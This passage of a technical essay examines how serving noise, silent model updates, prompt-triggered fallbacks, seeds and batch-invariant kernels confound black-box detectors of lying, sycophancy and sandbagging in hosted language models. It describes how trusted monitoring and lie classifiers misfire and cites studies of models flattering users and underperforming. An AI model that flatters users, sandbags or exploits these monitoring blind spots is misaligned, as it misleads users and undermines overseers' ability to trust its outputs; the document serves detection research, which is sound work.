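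Researchers have seen random variation mistaken for deception in real data. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Anthropic dataset mentioned earlier, which contains about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open-weight models. Some of the settings test *sycophancy*, in which a model changes its stated view to match the user's.

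At first, the researchers labelled an answer sycophantic if a hint about the user's opinion moved it towards that opinion. But the hint sometimes changed answers at random, in either direction, and this rule counted every change towards the user's view while ignoring changes away from it. Suppose a hint has no real effect on a model, but 5% of its 1,000 answers change by chance, equally often in each direction. Under this rule, the researchers would wrongly label about 25 answers sycophantic.

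Hopkins and colleagues then had GPT-5 review the candidate lies with full information about each case, including the correct answer. About 25% of all labels changed. For *self-sycophancy*, in which a model judges a message differently because it appears to be its own, 46% changed.

These percentages don't measure random variation alone, because the review also removed cases in which the model seemed confused, and judges often decided that sycophancy was not lying. GPT-5 also made mistakes. In a small check, it agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy examples, but on only 70% of the examples in which a model gave a false account of its reasoning. The evidence is strongest for sycophancy, where the researchers say many of the original labels were likely due to random variation.

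They did not trace that variation to serving noise. It may have come from random sampling, the changed prompt wording, or both. Their results show that a rule based on changed answers can mislabel honest behaviour on a large scale, but not how much the servers contributed.

Asking the model to confirm its answer may not remove these errors. Hopkins and colleagues asked "Are you sure?" to see whether the model would stand by a suspected lie. But a model can also stand by an accidental answer because that answer is already in the conversation. In Huang and Zhang's test, which involved no pressure from the user, the conversation contained a verdict that the model rarely gave. The model abandoned that verdict only 42% as often as it would have if each new verdict had been a fresh draw. A detector can therefore mistake an accidental answer for a lie that the model is maintaining.

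No published study appears to have measured how many honest models a lie detector flags as lying because of serving noise alone. The closest evidence is about refusals. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) sent identical prompts to three small open-weight models at temperature zero and changed only how the server batched them. Automated scoring gave a different label to 0.51% of responses to safety prompts, such as harmful requests, and to 0.14% of responses to questions about knowledge and reasoning.

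Kadadekar reviewed 63 of the apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were real. The automated scoring had often mistaken a reworded refusal for a change of decision. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated rate of change to about 0.16%. To check the cause of the changes, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed before. On a standard server, 22 changed again. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, none did, so batching very likely caused the changes.

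If yes-or-no answers changed by accident as rarely as these refusals, a 20-pair test that flags any contradiction would wrongly flag an honest model as lying about 3% of the time. In a larger comparison of 15 models, changes in batching altered between 0% and 2.39% of the safety labels, depending on the model, based on automated scoring alone. At a rate of 2.39%, the same test would wrongly flag an honest model about 38% of the time. All of these models were small, so the rates for large hosted models could be quite different.

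## What happens if the provider changes the model between calls?

Random noise averages out as a tester makes more calls, but the effect of a model change does not. An update affects every later call, so comparing answers from before and after the update mixes the effect of the new model with the effect of the new context. Making more calls doesn't separate the two effects and can make the tester more confident in the wrong explanation.

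Suppose the tester of the supply contract asks the neutral question on Monday and the pressured one on Thursday, and the provider updates the model in between. Pressure has no effect on either version, but the old one says "yes" 90% of the time and the new one 70%. The signal, (a − b)², is then 0.04, but would be zero if the model had not changed. A standard test set to a 5% false-positive rate will wrongly flag this model a little over a third of the time with 20 calls on each day, and about 95% of the time with 100.

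Measuring the noise floor doesn't reveal a model change between Monday and Thursday. Each day's calls all reach the same model, so the answers within each day vary no more than usual. An update can also hide a lie. If the old model answers "yes" 70% of the time and the new one 90%, but pressure lowers the new one's rate to 70%, Thursday's answers will match Monday's.

The tester can separate the two effects by asking both questions on both days, or by alternating between them so that an update affects both. If the provider updated the model after the third of five paraphrases in a C³ check, six of the ten pairs would contain one answer from each model.

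### How often do models change?

Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 API endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and looked for lasting shifts in the log probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance that one falls in a given three-day gap is about 0.7%, and the chance of at least one in a year is about 58%. A change between a Monday call and a Thursday call should therefore be rare in any single test, but a detector whose weights or threshold were set last year is much more likely to be used on a changed model.

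Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in 6.9 endpoint-years. OpenAI's result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. All but three of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect to know exactly what they are getting.

No provider confirmed these suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. The researchers also set a strict threshold, so they probably missed smaller changes.

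### What can change behind one name

The most obvious thing a provider can change is the weights. In an early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved. The researchers compared two versions that they knew were different, so the result shows how much a model can change in three months. It doesn't show that OpenAI concealed the change, although people often cite it as an example of a silent one.

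A later case is closer to what an API tester would face. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and scored another model's replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery, and helpful behaviour, such as pushback. In October 2025 they tested gpt-5-chat-latest on 14 conversations and compared the scores with those from an earlier benchmark that had used the same model name in August. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but by October helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar ratio.

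There were only 14 conversations, and different people ran the two tests. But chatgpt-4o-latest scored about the same both times, so a difference in the set-up probably doesn't explain the reversal. A tester who had asked neutral questions in August and pressured ones in October might have concluded that the pressure had a large effect.

A provider can also change a model's numerical precision through *quantization*, which stores the weights in fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its logits. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers may quietly do this to save money, or switch to lighter models when traffic is heavy, but they present these as possibilities, not documented cases. Anthropic denies the second practice, stating that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

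Anthropic made that statement after faults in its serving software had degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three faults. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into the output, and the third made the system select poor output too often. According to the incident notice that Willison reproduces, one of the faults affected some Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4 and became more common from August 29.

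On that day, a routine change in load balancing sent more short requests to servers meant for very long prompts. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, according to passages quoted from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so the same model was far steadier through one provider than another.

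The routing was sticky, so a user who reached the wrong server once was likely to reach it again. One tester's calls could therefore have come mostly from faulty servers on one day and mostly from healthy ones on another, with the same effect as an update. If each call had instead carried an independent 16% chance of reaching the wrong server, a tester sampling at temperature 1 would only have seen a somewhat higher noise floor, as with independent serving noise.

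System prompts and default settings can change as well. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in its coding products:

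- On March 4 it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and on April 7 it reversed this.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. It fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, which it withdrew four days later after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

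None of these changes affected the API, so a tester could have seen drift when questioning the model through Claude Code but not when calling it directly. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

Changing a model's reasoning setting can affect its behaviour as much as changing its weights. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as if all the training advice had been correct, even when three-quarters of it was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A provider that shortened a model's reasoning could therefore expose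 behaviour that earlier tests had missed.

### When the prompt decides which model answers

Alternating the calls protects a tester from model changes over time, but not from a provider that chooses the model based on the prompt's content, because the model then changes whenever the context does.

The model that answers can change from one call to the next, as happened with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. Through the API, the user received a refusal unless they had arranged for Opus to retry the request. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its main index.

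A model switch is especially likely to affect tests for sandbagging, because they often cover the dangerous subjects that these classifiers look for. Suppose a tester runs C³ on a biology question with fallback turned on, and the classifier flags two of the five paraphrases. Opus answers those two and Fable answers the other three, so a high score may reflect a difference in knowledge between two honest models. The switch would affect a MASK-style check more if the pressured prompt always triggered the classifier and the neutral one never did, because every comparison would then be between answers from different models.

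According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, once a conversation has fallen back, its later requests go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. A detector that asks 48 follow-up questions after a suspected lie could therefore send them all to the fallback model instead of the original.

The tester can see this kind of switch because the API response includes the name of the model that answered, and can discard comparisons that involve two models. Anthropic also released Fable 5 with a less visible measure for requests about developing frontier language models. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the model's documentation, which said that Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on these requests by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's activations or applying a small amount of extra training, without falling back to another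 model or telling the user.

A consistency check might well have flagged the resulting answers as sandbagging. That would have fairly described the service as a whole, but Anthropic rather than the model had decided to give worse help, and the answers would have been weak evidence about what the model believed. Anthropic apologised on June 11 after a backlash, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). Anthropic's documentation now lists these requests among those its classifiers can openly refuse.

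### What a model name guarantees

Providers typically offer model names that refer to a fixed version and often include a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Other names, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, are aliases that the provider can point at a new version at any time. A tester should use a dated name if there is one. By offering it, the provider signals that the model will stay the same, but Chauvin and colleagues note that users have no practical way to verify this.

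Fixing the model version also doesn't keep everything around the model constant. Sonnet 4's name stayed the same while Anthropic's servers misrouted its requests, and Fable 5's name stayed the same under the invisible limits.

The model name in a response mainly helps a tester detect a declared switch, and even then the tester has to know what the name refers to. When one Claude model takes over from another, Anthropic's API reports the new model's resolved name, but for the model originally requested it repeats the name the tester sent. If that name was an alias, it doesn't identify the version used.

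OpenAI's chat API has also returned a *system fingerprint*, a short code for the configuration of the servers. A new code shows that OpenAI changed the configuration, but an unchanged code is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because the tester has to trust OpenAI that the code covers every relevant change.

### When a detector recognises the model

A detector trained on examples of lies can also mistake a change of model for a lie. The sandbagging classifier that Lin and colleagues tested had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. Its detection rate fell from 89% to 2% when a single model had written all the text. It could even tell two sets of honest text apart with high accuracy, provided that different models had written them.

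Suppose such a classifier was trained on lies written mostly by model A and honest answers written mostly by model B. If a provider replaced B with A under the same name, the classifier would probably start labeling the model's answers as lies, and the reverse swap would make the model seem to have become honest. This is an inference from Lin and colleagues' results, since they did not test a swap behind an API. It is more convincing for a switch between unrelated models than for a minor update, which may barely change the writing style.

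Researchers found a related problem with *trusted monitoring*, in which a second model rates how suspicious an answer looks. Suspicion scores had a correlation of −0.66 with correctness, so wrong answers tended to look suspicious whether or not the model was lying. An update that made a model worse at a task, as happened to GPT-4 with prime numbers, could raise its suspicion scores without making it less honest.

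C³ depends on neither kind of pattern, but its 67% detection rate assumes that one model gave all the answers.

Detectors based on follow-up questions may share the classifier's weakness. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities of a model's answers to such questions to tell hosted models apart, including models that a provider had misrepresented. They used the same kind of data to distinguish an ordinary model from one whose system prompt told it to answer incorrectly. Pacchiardi and colleagues' lie detector uses answers of this kind, so its score could plausibly change either because the model is lying or because the provider has changed the model.

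### How an outsider can detect a change

What confuses a lie detector can serve as a test for swaps. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two samples. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference and from the API, or from one API at two different times, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Their statistic, *maximum mean discrepancy*, compares the similarity of answers within each set with the similarity between sets:

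MMD² = similarity within set 1 + similarity within set 2 − 2 × similarity between sets

For one-word answers, let the similarity be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. If p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities of answer c in the two sets, the formula becomes Σ_c (p(c) − q(c))², which is twice the signal in a consistency check. Both tests measure how much two answer distributions differ. A swap test keeps the prompt fixed to detect a change in the model, while a consistency check changes the prompt and relies on the model staying the same.

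Log probabilities make the comparison much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x" and request a single token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They do this ten times on each side and average the log probability of each token i, giving ā_i before and b̄_i after. With n tokens, the statistic is

S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

Serving noise keeps S above zero even when nothing has changed. To allow for this, the software repeatedly shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups of ten and recalculates S. If very few shuffles give a value as large as the original, the model or its servers have probably changed. Shuffling assumes that the calls are independent, so two short bursts of calls under different traffic could cause a false alarm. The researchers monitored real endpoints by comparing windows of 24 hourly calls, which cover a whole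 day's traffic.

They compared the methods on 290 altered versions of five small models. Log-probability tracking had an average AUROC of 0.915 for distinguishing altered models from the originals, against 0.878 for a test that compared scores on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Log-probability tracking is their own method, and they deliberately concentrated on small changes. Model Equality Testing should do better when a provider substitutes an entirely different model.

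Other methods need a copy of the model or a library of earlier answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a copy the tester runs. The test checks whether the API's answer ranks among the others as chance would predict, and it works only for open-weight models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) matched answers to 500 chosen test questions with stored answers and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

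| Method | What the API must return | Calls to the API | What it detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 before and 10 after | Removal of about 0.1% of the weights |
| Model Equality Testing, as Chauvin and colleagues ran it | Text | 250 before and 250 after | Removal of half the weights |
| Algebra scores | Text | 1,000 before and 1,000 after | Removal of about 6% of the weights |
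| Rank-based test | Text | One per prompt, plus about 100 on a local copy | Differences from the local copy |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | Text | 500, plus stored answers | Which known model is answering |
| Follow-up questions (Sam and colleagues) | Answer probabilities | One per question | Which model is answering, or a prompt to answer wrongly |

A swap test can detect a change without showing whether it matters. Chauvin and colleagues' method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and a change that shifts the reply to "x" may not affect answers about a contract. This kind of monitoring would also miss a fallback that depends on the topic, since the prompt "x" would be unlikely to trigger a biology classifier.

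In a preliminary run of Kaplan's experiments, an overall score for seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted. This is a reason to test the behaviour of interest directly. Kaplan also recommends a *null test*, which measures the noise floor by comparing two samples from an unchanged model. Chen and colleagues' study included a similar comparison, and Kaplan reports that outputs from the same version disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

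In the contract example, the most direct test for an update is to ask Monday's neutral question again on Thursday. With rates of 90% and 70%, the tester would need about 100 calls on each day to detect the update reliably. If the server always gave the same output when nothing had changed, one different answer to a repeated request would be enough to show that something had changed.

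## What does a fixed seed restore?

A seed is the API setting that comes closest to making a hosted model repeatable. When OpenAI introduced one in November 2023, it said outputs would mostly be identical if the seed, the other request parameters and the server configuration all matched. The seed fixes the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens. It does not affect the logits, which can still change with the order in which the server adds numbers.

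### One draw with a fixed random number

Software that samples tokens usually gets its random numbers from a formula that turns a starting number called the seed into a long, random-looking sequence. The same seed always produces the same sequence. To pick a token, the software can lay the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, take the next number in the sequence, and choose the token whose stretch of the line contains that number.

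Suppose the tester asks about the supply contract at temperature 1, and a small change in the logits moves two percentage points of probability from "yes" to "no".

| Token | Probability | Stretch of the line | Probability after the shift | Stretch after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 60% | 0 to 0.60 | 58% | 0 to 0.58 |
| no | 30% | 0.60 to 0.90 | 32% | 0.58 to 0.90 |
| unclear | 10% | 0.90 to 1 | 10% | 0.90 to 1 |

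If the seed produces the number 0.47, the model answers "yes" before and after the shift. If it produces 0.59, the model answers "yes" before the shift and "no" after it. The shift changes the answer only when the number is between 0.58 and 0.60, which happens for 2% of seeds. Without a fixed seed, two answers drawn from the original probabilities would disagree 54% of the time.

Seeded sampling and greedy decoding are vulnerable to serving noise at different tokens. Suppose the noise shifts the gap between two logits by 0.125. Under greedy decoding, this can't change a token that has a 90% probability, but it can easily reverse a near-tie. With a fixed seed at temperature 1, the same shift changes the 90% token for about 1% of seeds and a near-tied token for about 3%. A fixed seed therefore makes near-ties much more stable than they are under greedy decoding, but leaves a small risk of a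 change at every step where the next token is at all uncertain.

This assumes the software always lays out the tokens in the same order. If it sorts them from most to least probable, a shift that reverses the top two also swaps their places on the line, and nearly every seed then gives a different answer. An outside tester can't see which method the provider uses.

### How long two seeded runs agree

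As with greedy decoding, two runs are more likely to differ the longer the answer is. If a shift in the logits changes the chosen token with probability q at each step, independently of the other steps, then after n tokens

P(texts differ) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.001, half of all pairs diverge within about 690 tokens. To keep 95% of pairs identical, the tester would have to limit answers to about 50 tokens.

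Once two runs produce different text, the seed has little further influence, because the software applies the same sequence of random numbers to different probabilities. The runs may still reach the same conclusion. If two runs that have diverged each end in "yes" 90% of the time, independently of each other, their final answers disagree in 18% of cases.

| Tokens before the answer is complete | Texts differ | Final answers disagree |
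|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.9% |
| 500 | 39% | 7% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 18% |

The figures for 50 and 500 tokens are probably a little high, because two runs that diverge late share most of their reasoning. They are also averages, and two calls that happen to follow the same arithmetic path on the server will produce identical answers of any length.

A fixed seed therefore helps most with short, direct answers. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens before answering, the seed removes almost none of the sampling noise in the answer, even if the final answer is only "yes" or "no".

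Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, illustrates the effect in its documentation with three requests for a story about the origin of the universe, all with identical settings, including a seed of 42. Two of the stories contain the sentence "Then, suddenly, a tiny point of light appeared." One then describes what the point of light contained, and the other describes this as the moment the universe was born. Microsoft warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the server fingerprint both match.

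A seed also can't remove noise that doesn't come from the random draw. Larsen used seeds 42 to 46 at each of four temperatures. At temperature zero there is no random draw, yet 4.9% of harmful requests to Gemma 3 12B and 12.0% of those to Qwen 3 8B received different labels across the five runs. Those changes must come from serving noise or judge errors. At temperature 1, the figures were 12.6% and 18.4%. If the same sources cause about as many changes at temperature 1, a seed that fixed the draw perfectly would still leave about two-fifths of the label changes for Gemma and two-thirds for Qwen.

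### Using the same seeds in both contexts

Seeds have a second use that doesn't require repeatable answers. A tester who compares a neutral question with a pressured one can send both with seed 1, then both with seed 2, and so on, a technique statisticians call *common random numbers*. If the random number for seed 1 favours "yes", it does so in both contexts, so part of the sampling noise cancels out of the comparison.

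Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability a in the neutral context and b under pressure, and "yes" starts at 0 on the line both times. The answers then disagree only if the random number falls between a and b:

disagreement with shared seeds = |a − b|

With separate seeds, the rate is a + b − 2ab, as before.

| "Yes" when asked neutrally | "Yes" under pressure | Disagreement, separate seeds | Disagreement, shared seeds |
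|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 30% | 66% | 60% |

In the top row pressure has no effect, so with shared seeds only serving noise can make the answers disagree.

The gain in precision is largest when pressure has a small effect. The tester estimates that effect by averaging the difference between the two answers, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The variance of that difference is

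separate seeds: a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)

shared seeds: |a − b| − (a − b)²

For a drop from 60% to 50%, sharing seeds reduces the variance from 0.49 to 0.09, so 100 pairs with shared seeds are about as informative as 540 with separate ones. For a drop from 90% to 30%, the variance falls only from 0.30 to 0.24, making 100 pairs equivalent to about 125, but an effect that large is easy to detect even with separate seeds.

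The technique works best when the two prompts are similar and the answer is the first word of the reply, because the same random number then selects "yes" or "no" in both contexts. The benefit fades quickly in longer replies. A neutral prompt might produce "Yes, under clause 4", while a prompt that casts the model as a sales assistant produces "Thank you for your question". The random number that selected "Yes" in the first reply selected "Thank" in the second, where a later, unrelated number determines the answer about the price. Once the replies diverge in this way, their answers disagree about as often as they would with separate seeds.

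Different prompts also change the probabilities far more than serving noise does. If they change the chosen token at 5% of steps, 92% of reply pairs will diverge within 50 tokens. Shared seeds would therefore help little with MASK, whose pressured replies can run to several sentences. The tester could demand a one-word answer, but that would prevent the model from evading the question.

Providers don't promise that a shared seed will produce the same random numbers in different contexts. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes the seed as a way to get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs when the prompt and all other parameters also match. A provider could offer that and still use the prompt's text to help start the random sequence, in which case two contexts with the same seed would get unrelated numbers. The tester can check this by comparing how often answers agree across contexts with shared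 seeds and with different ones. If the rates are the same, sharing seeds hasn't helped, though it has done little harm.

### Why resampling needs many seeds

A tester who repeats one seed will underestimate how much a model's answers vary. Suppose the model says "yes" 60% of the time, and serving noise makes two one-word answers with the same seed disagree 2% of the time. Answers with different seeds would disagree 48% of the time. The correlation between answers with the same seed is therefore 1 − 0.02/0.48, or about 0.96, so twenty of them carry about as much information as one.

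The identical answers would make the noise floor look close to zero, as would calls that share the same serving noise. A better plan is to use each seed from 1 to 100 once in each context. Even a few different seeds may not be enough. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, Larsen found that the majority of three responses matched the majority of all five only about 95% of the time.

However, new random numbers don't guarantee varied answers. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, sent six hosted models 200 requests each for six random numbers between 1 and 49, without setting a temperature or a seed. If the draws were truly random, the chance of any set repeating among 200 would be 0.14%. GPT-5.6 Luna produced only eight different sets in its 200 answers. When the prompt was "Pick six lottery numbers between 1 and 49", it gave the same set 48 times out of 50.

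The model may have a strong preference for those numbers. But Żatuchin did not rule out that some providers had stored earlier answers and returned them when they received the same prompt again. A stored answer would affect a resampling test in the same way as a repeated seed, because the tester would count one draw many times.

### What the main APIs offer in late 2026

Many of the strongest hosted models don't offer the settings that these methods need. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature and any request for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support "none", so neither option is available on them.

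The guide doesn't mention the seed. OpenAI has deprecated the seed parameter in Chat Completions, its older chat API, and directs GPT-6 users to the newer Responses API. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that the Responses API has no seed parameter. Chat Completions returns a system fingerprint, but the fingerprint doesn't make answers repeatable.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature parameter, and Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also offers no seed parameter and lists none for log probabilities.

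Google's *Content generation parameters* describes the most control. In July 2026, before the release of Gemini 4, it still listed a seed and a temperature, and its sample code set the temperature to 0 and the seed to 5. Google describes the seed as a "best effort" and calls responses at temperature zero "mostly deterministic". The page also documented log probabilities in December 2025, but that entry was missing by July.

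| Models | Seed | Temperature | Log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Deprecated in Chat Completions | Not supported | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Deprecated in Chat Completions | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5 | None | Default only | None |
| Gemini, July 2026 | Best effort | Adjustable | Not listed on the parameters page |

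Turning off reasoning would at least shorten the text in which two runs can diverge. Opus 5 allows this except at its two highest effort levels. Fable 5.2 doesn't allow it, and Anthropic found that an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" doesn't stop the model from reasoning at medium effort or above. At those levels, even a one-word answer will usually follow reasoning of unknown length.

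### When "temperature zero" is not a setting

When an API rejects a temperature setting, the tester at least learns that the setting is unavailable. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who tried 0.1 on GPT-5 nano got an error because the model supports only the default value of 1. Other services accept the value and ignore it. Anthropic's API returns an error for a non-default temperature on Claude Sonnet 5, but according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, OpenRouter's gateway accepts the same request and ignores the temperature.

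Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, checked two reasoning models while testing 38 models on graduate economics problems. OpenAI's API rejects a temperature setting for GPT-5.5, but when Akimitsu requested 1.5 through OpenRouter, the model returned a normal six-token answer and no error. OpenRouter therefore accepts the request, but the result doesn't show what it does with the value, because a six-token answer could look normal at almost any temperature.

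Akimitsu also sent DeepSeek R1 the same problem twice at temperature zero. Both calls gave the same correct answer, but the visible derivations differed token by token and the amount of reasoning differed by about 13%. Serving noise could have caused this over such a long text, so two calls don't prove that the model ignored the setting. DeepSeek's own documentation, which Akimitsu quotes, is better evidence. It states that setting the temperature will cause no error "but will also have no effect".

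Akimitsu requested temperature zero throughout the main study too, including in calls to models that don't support it. For those models, "temperature zero" describes the request and not how the model chose its tokens.

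## What does batch-invariant inference restore?

A seed fixes the random draws, but the logits can still vary with server load. *Batch-invariant inference* removes that variation by keeping a request's logits bitwise identical no matter which other requests share its batch. If the seed is also fixed, an unchanged deployment should return the same text for the same request, at any temperature and for answers of any length.

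### One order for every sum

Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add a request's numbers in the same order however full the batch is. The three operations that involve long sums each needed a different change:

- For *RMSNorm*, a single core always adds up all of one request's squares, even if the batch is small and other cores sit idle. This costs little because small batches finish quickly anyway.
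- For *matrix multiplication*, the engineers compile one kernel configuration and use it for every batch size. It never splits a sum among cores or switches to another hardware instruction. The lab put the loss of speed at about 20%, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a 63% lower peak speed on one of the multiplications in Llama 3.1 8B.
- For *attention*, the text can be so long that the kernel has to split the sum. Ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces to suit the load, so 1,000 tokens might form four pieces of 250 at one moment and two of 500 at another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of a piece instead. With 256 tokens per piece, 1,000 tokens always form three full pieces and one of 232. The server also lays out cached and new tokens as one sequence first, so that a cached beginning doesn't move the boundaries.

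With these kernels, all 1,000 of the lab's answers about Richard Feynman were identical, whereas the ordinary kernels had produced 80 different answers. The lab measured the slowdown on a separate job, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The researchers had put little effort into making the new kernels fast. The job took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels and 55 with the new ones, or 42 after the researchers improved the attention kernel.

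### Deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, soon adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster attention kernels. In tests of 50 trials each, ordinary SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs where the deterministic mode produced one. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is still much slower.

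SGLang's mode also works above temperature zero. The software adds a random number g_i to each token's scaled logit and takes the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest z_i / T + g_i, where g_i = −log(−log u_i)

Each u_i is a number between 0 and 1 that the software computes from the seed. With this choice of g_i, the software selects each token with exactly its softmax probability, so the answers are as varied as in ordinary sampling, but the same prompt and seed always give the same answer.

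Other customers' sampling settings can still change a seeded answer. In *Detent*, a November 2026 paper on faster deterministic serving, Xin, Feng and colleagues tested SGLang's seeded sampling in batches that mixed these settings. The seeded answers changed in all 20 cases where another request used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which restricts the draw to the most likely tokens. They stayed the same when every request sampled by temperature alone. A public API receives requests with all of these settings, so a provider would have to fix this before it could promise repeatable answers.

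vLLM's version of batch-invariant inference is in beta, according to its guide, *Batch Invariance*. The operator turns it on when starting the server, and a customer cannot request it for a single call.

### Cheaper ways to get the same answer

An operator who turns on one of these modes slows down every request, including those whose senders don't care about repeatability. Gond and colleagues found that a server running ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second, and that adding an eleventh raised this to 931. If the eleventh needed a deterministic answer, SGLang had to run the whole batch on the slow kernels, and throughput fell by 56% to about 415. That loss is large even for their own results. In their tests with thousands of requests, the deterministic mode reduced throughput by between 24% and 36%.

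The LLM-42 system relies on a property of most ordinary kernels: if the batch size stays the same, a request gets the same result regardless of its position in the batch or what the other requests contain. LLM-42 first generates tokens at full speed, then runs a window of them, typically 32 to 64, through the model again in a batch of fixed size. If the two runs agree, the server releases the tokens. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the second run, and generates the rest again. It also replaces the internal results stored during the fast run, which could otherwise carry small differences into later tokens.

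In the eleven-request example, LLM-42 kept throughput at 911 tokens per second. The server checks only the requests that are flagged for it, so the other customers lose little speed. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CORUN* that LLM-42 is slower than batch-invariant kernels when every customer wants deterministic answers. They also found that it rejected 18% of the fast tokens from Qwen3-8B and 45% of those from a larger model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. They suggest that a tiny difference can change which sub-networks a token passes through.

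Zhao and colleagues' own system, CoRun, avoids checking by keeping the batch size fixed. It processes each prompt alone. When it generates answers, it fills unused places in the batch with dummy tokens, so the kernels always process a batch of the same size, for example 256 requests. On three large models, this gave 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. CoRun suits a busy server, since with only one real request it was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padded size exceeded 64. Zhao and colleagues support their claim of determinism with a mathematical argument, but they tested it on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per answer.

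Detent makes a smaller change. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and the variation comes from software that chooses among them based on the batch. Detent fixes the few values that choice depends on, tuning them in advance for the expected traffic. It increased the time per output token by 4% to 17%, compared with 67% to more than 900% for the modes built into SGLang and vLLM. Some of the largest gaps come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, but in two comparisons without that problem, the built-in modes were still about half as fast as Detent.

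Xin and colleagues also gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. With standard SGLang, the load changed the text of 790 answers and the final result of 33 (2.5% of the problems). With SGLang's deterministic mode, the load changed neither the text nor the final results, and accuracy was about the same. If Detent's overhead is similarly low on other models, overhead will no longer be a strong reason for providers to avoid deterministic serving.

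### Is the whole system deterministic?

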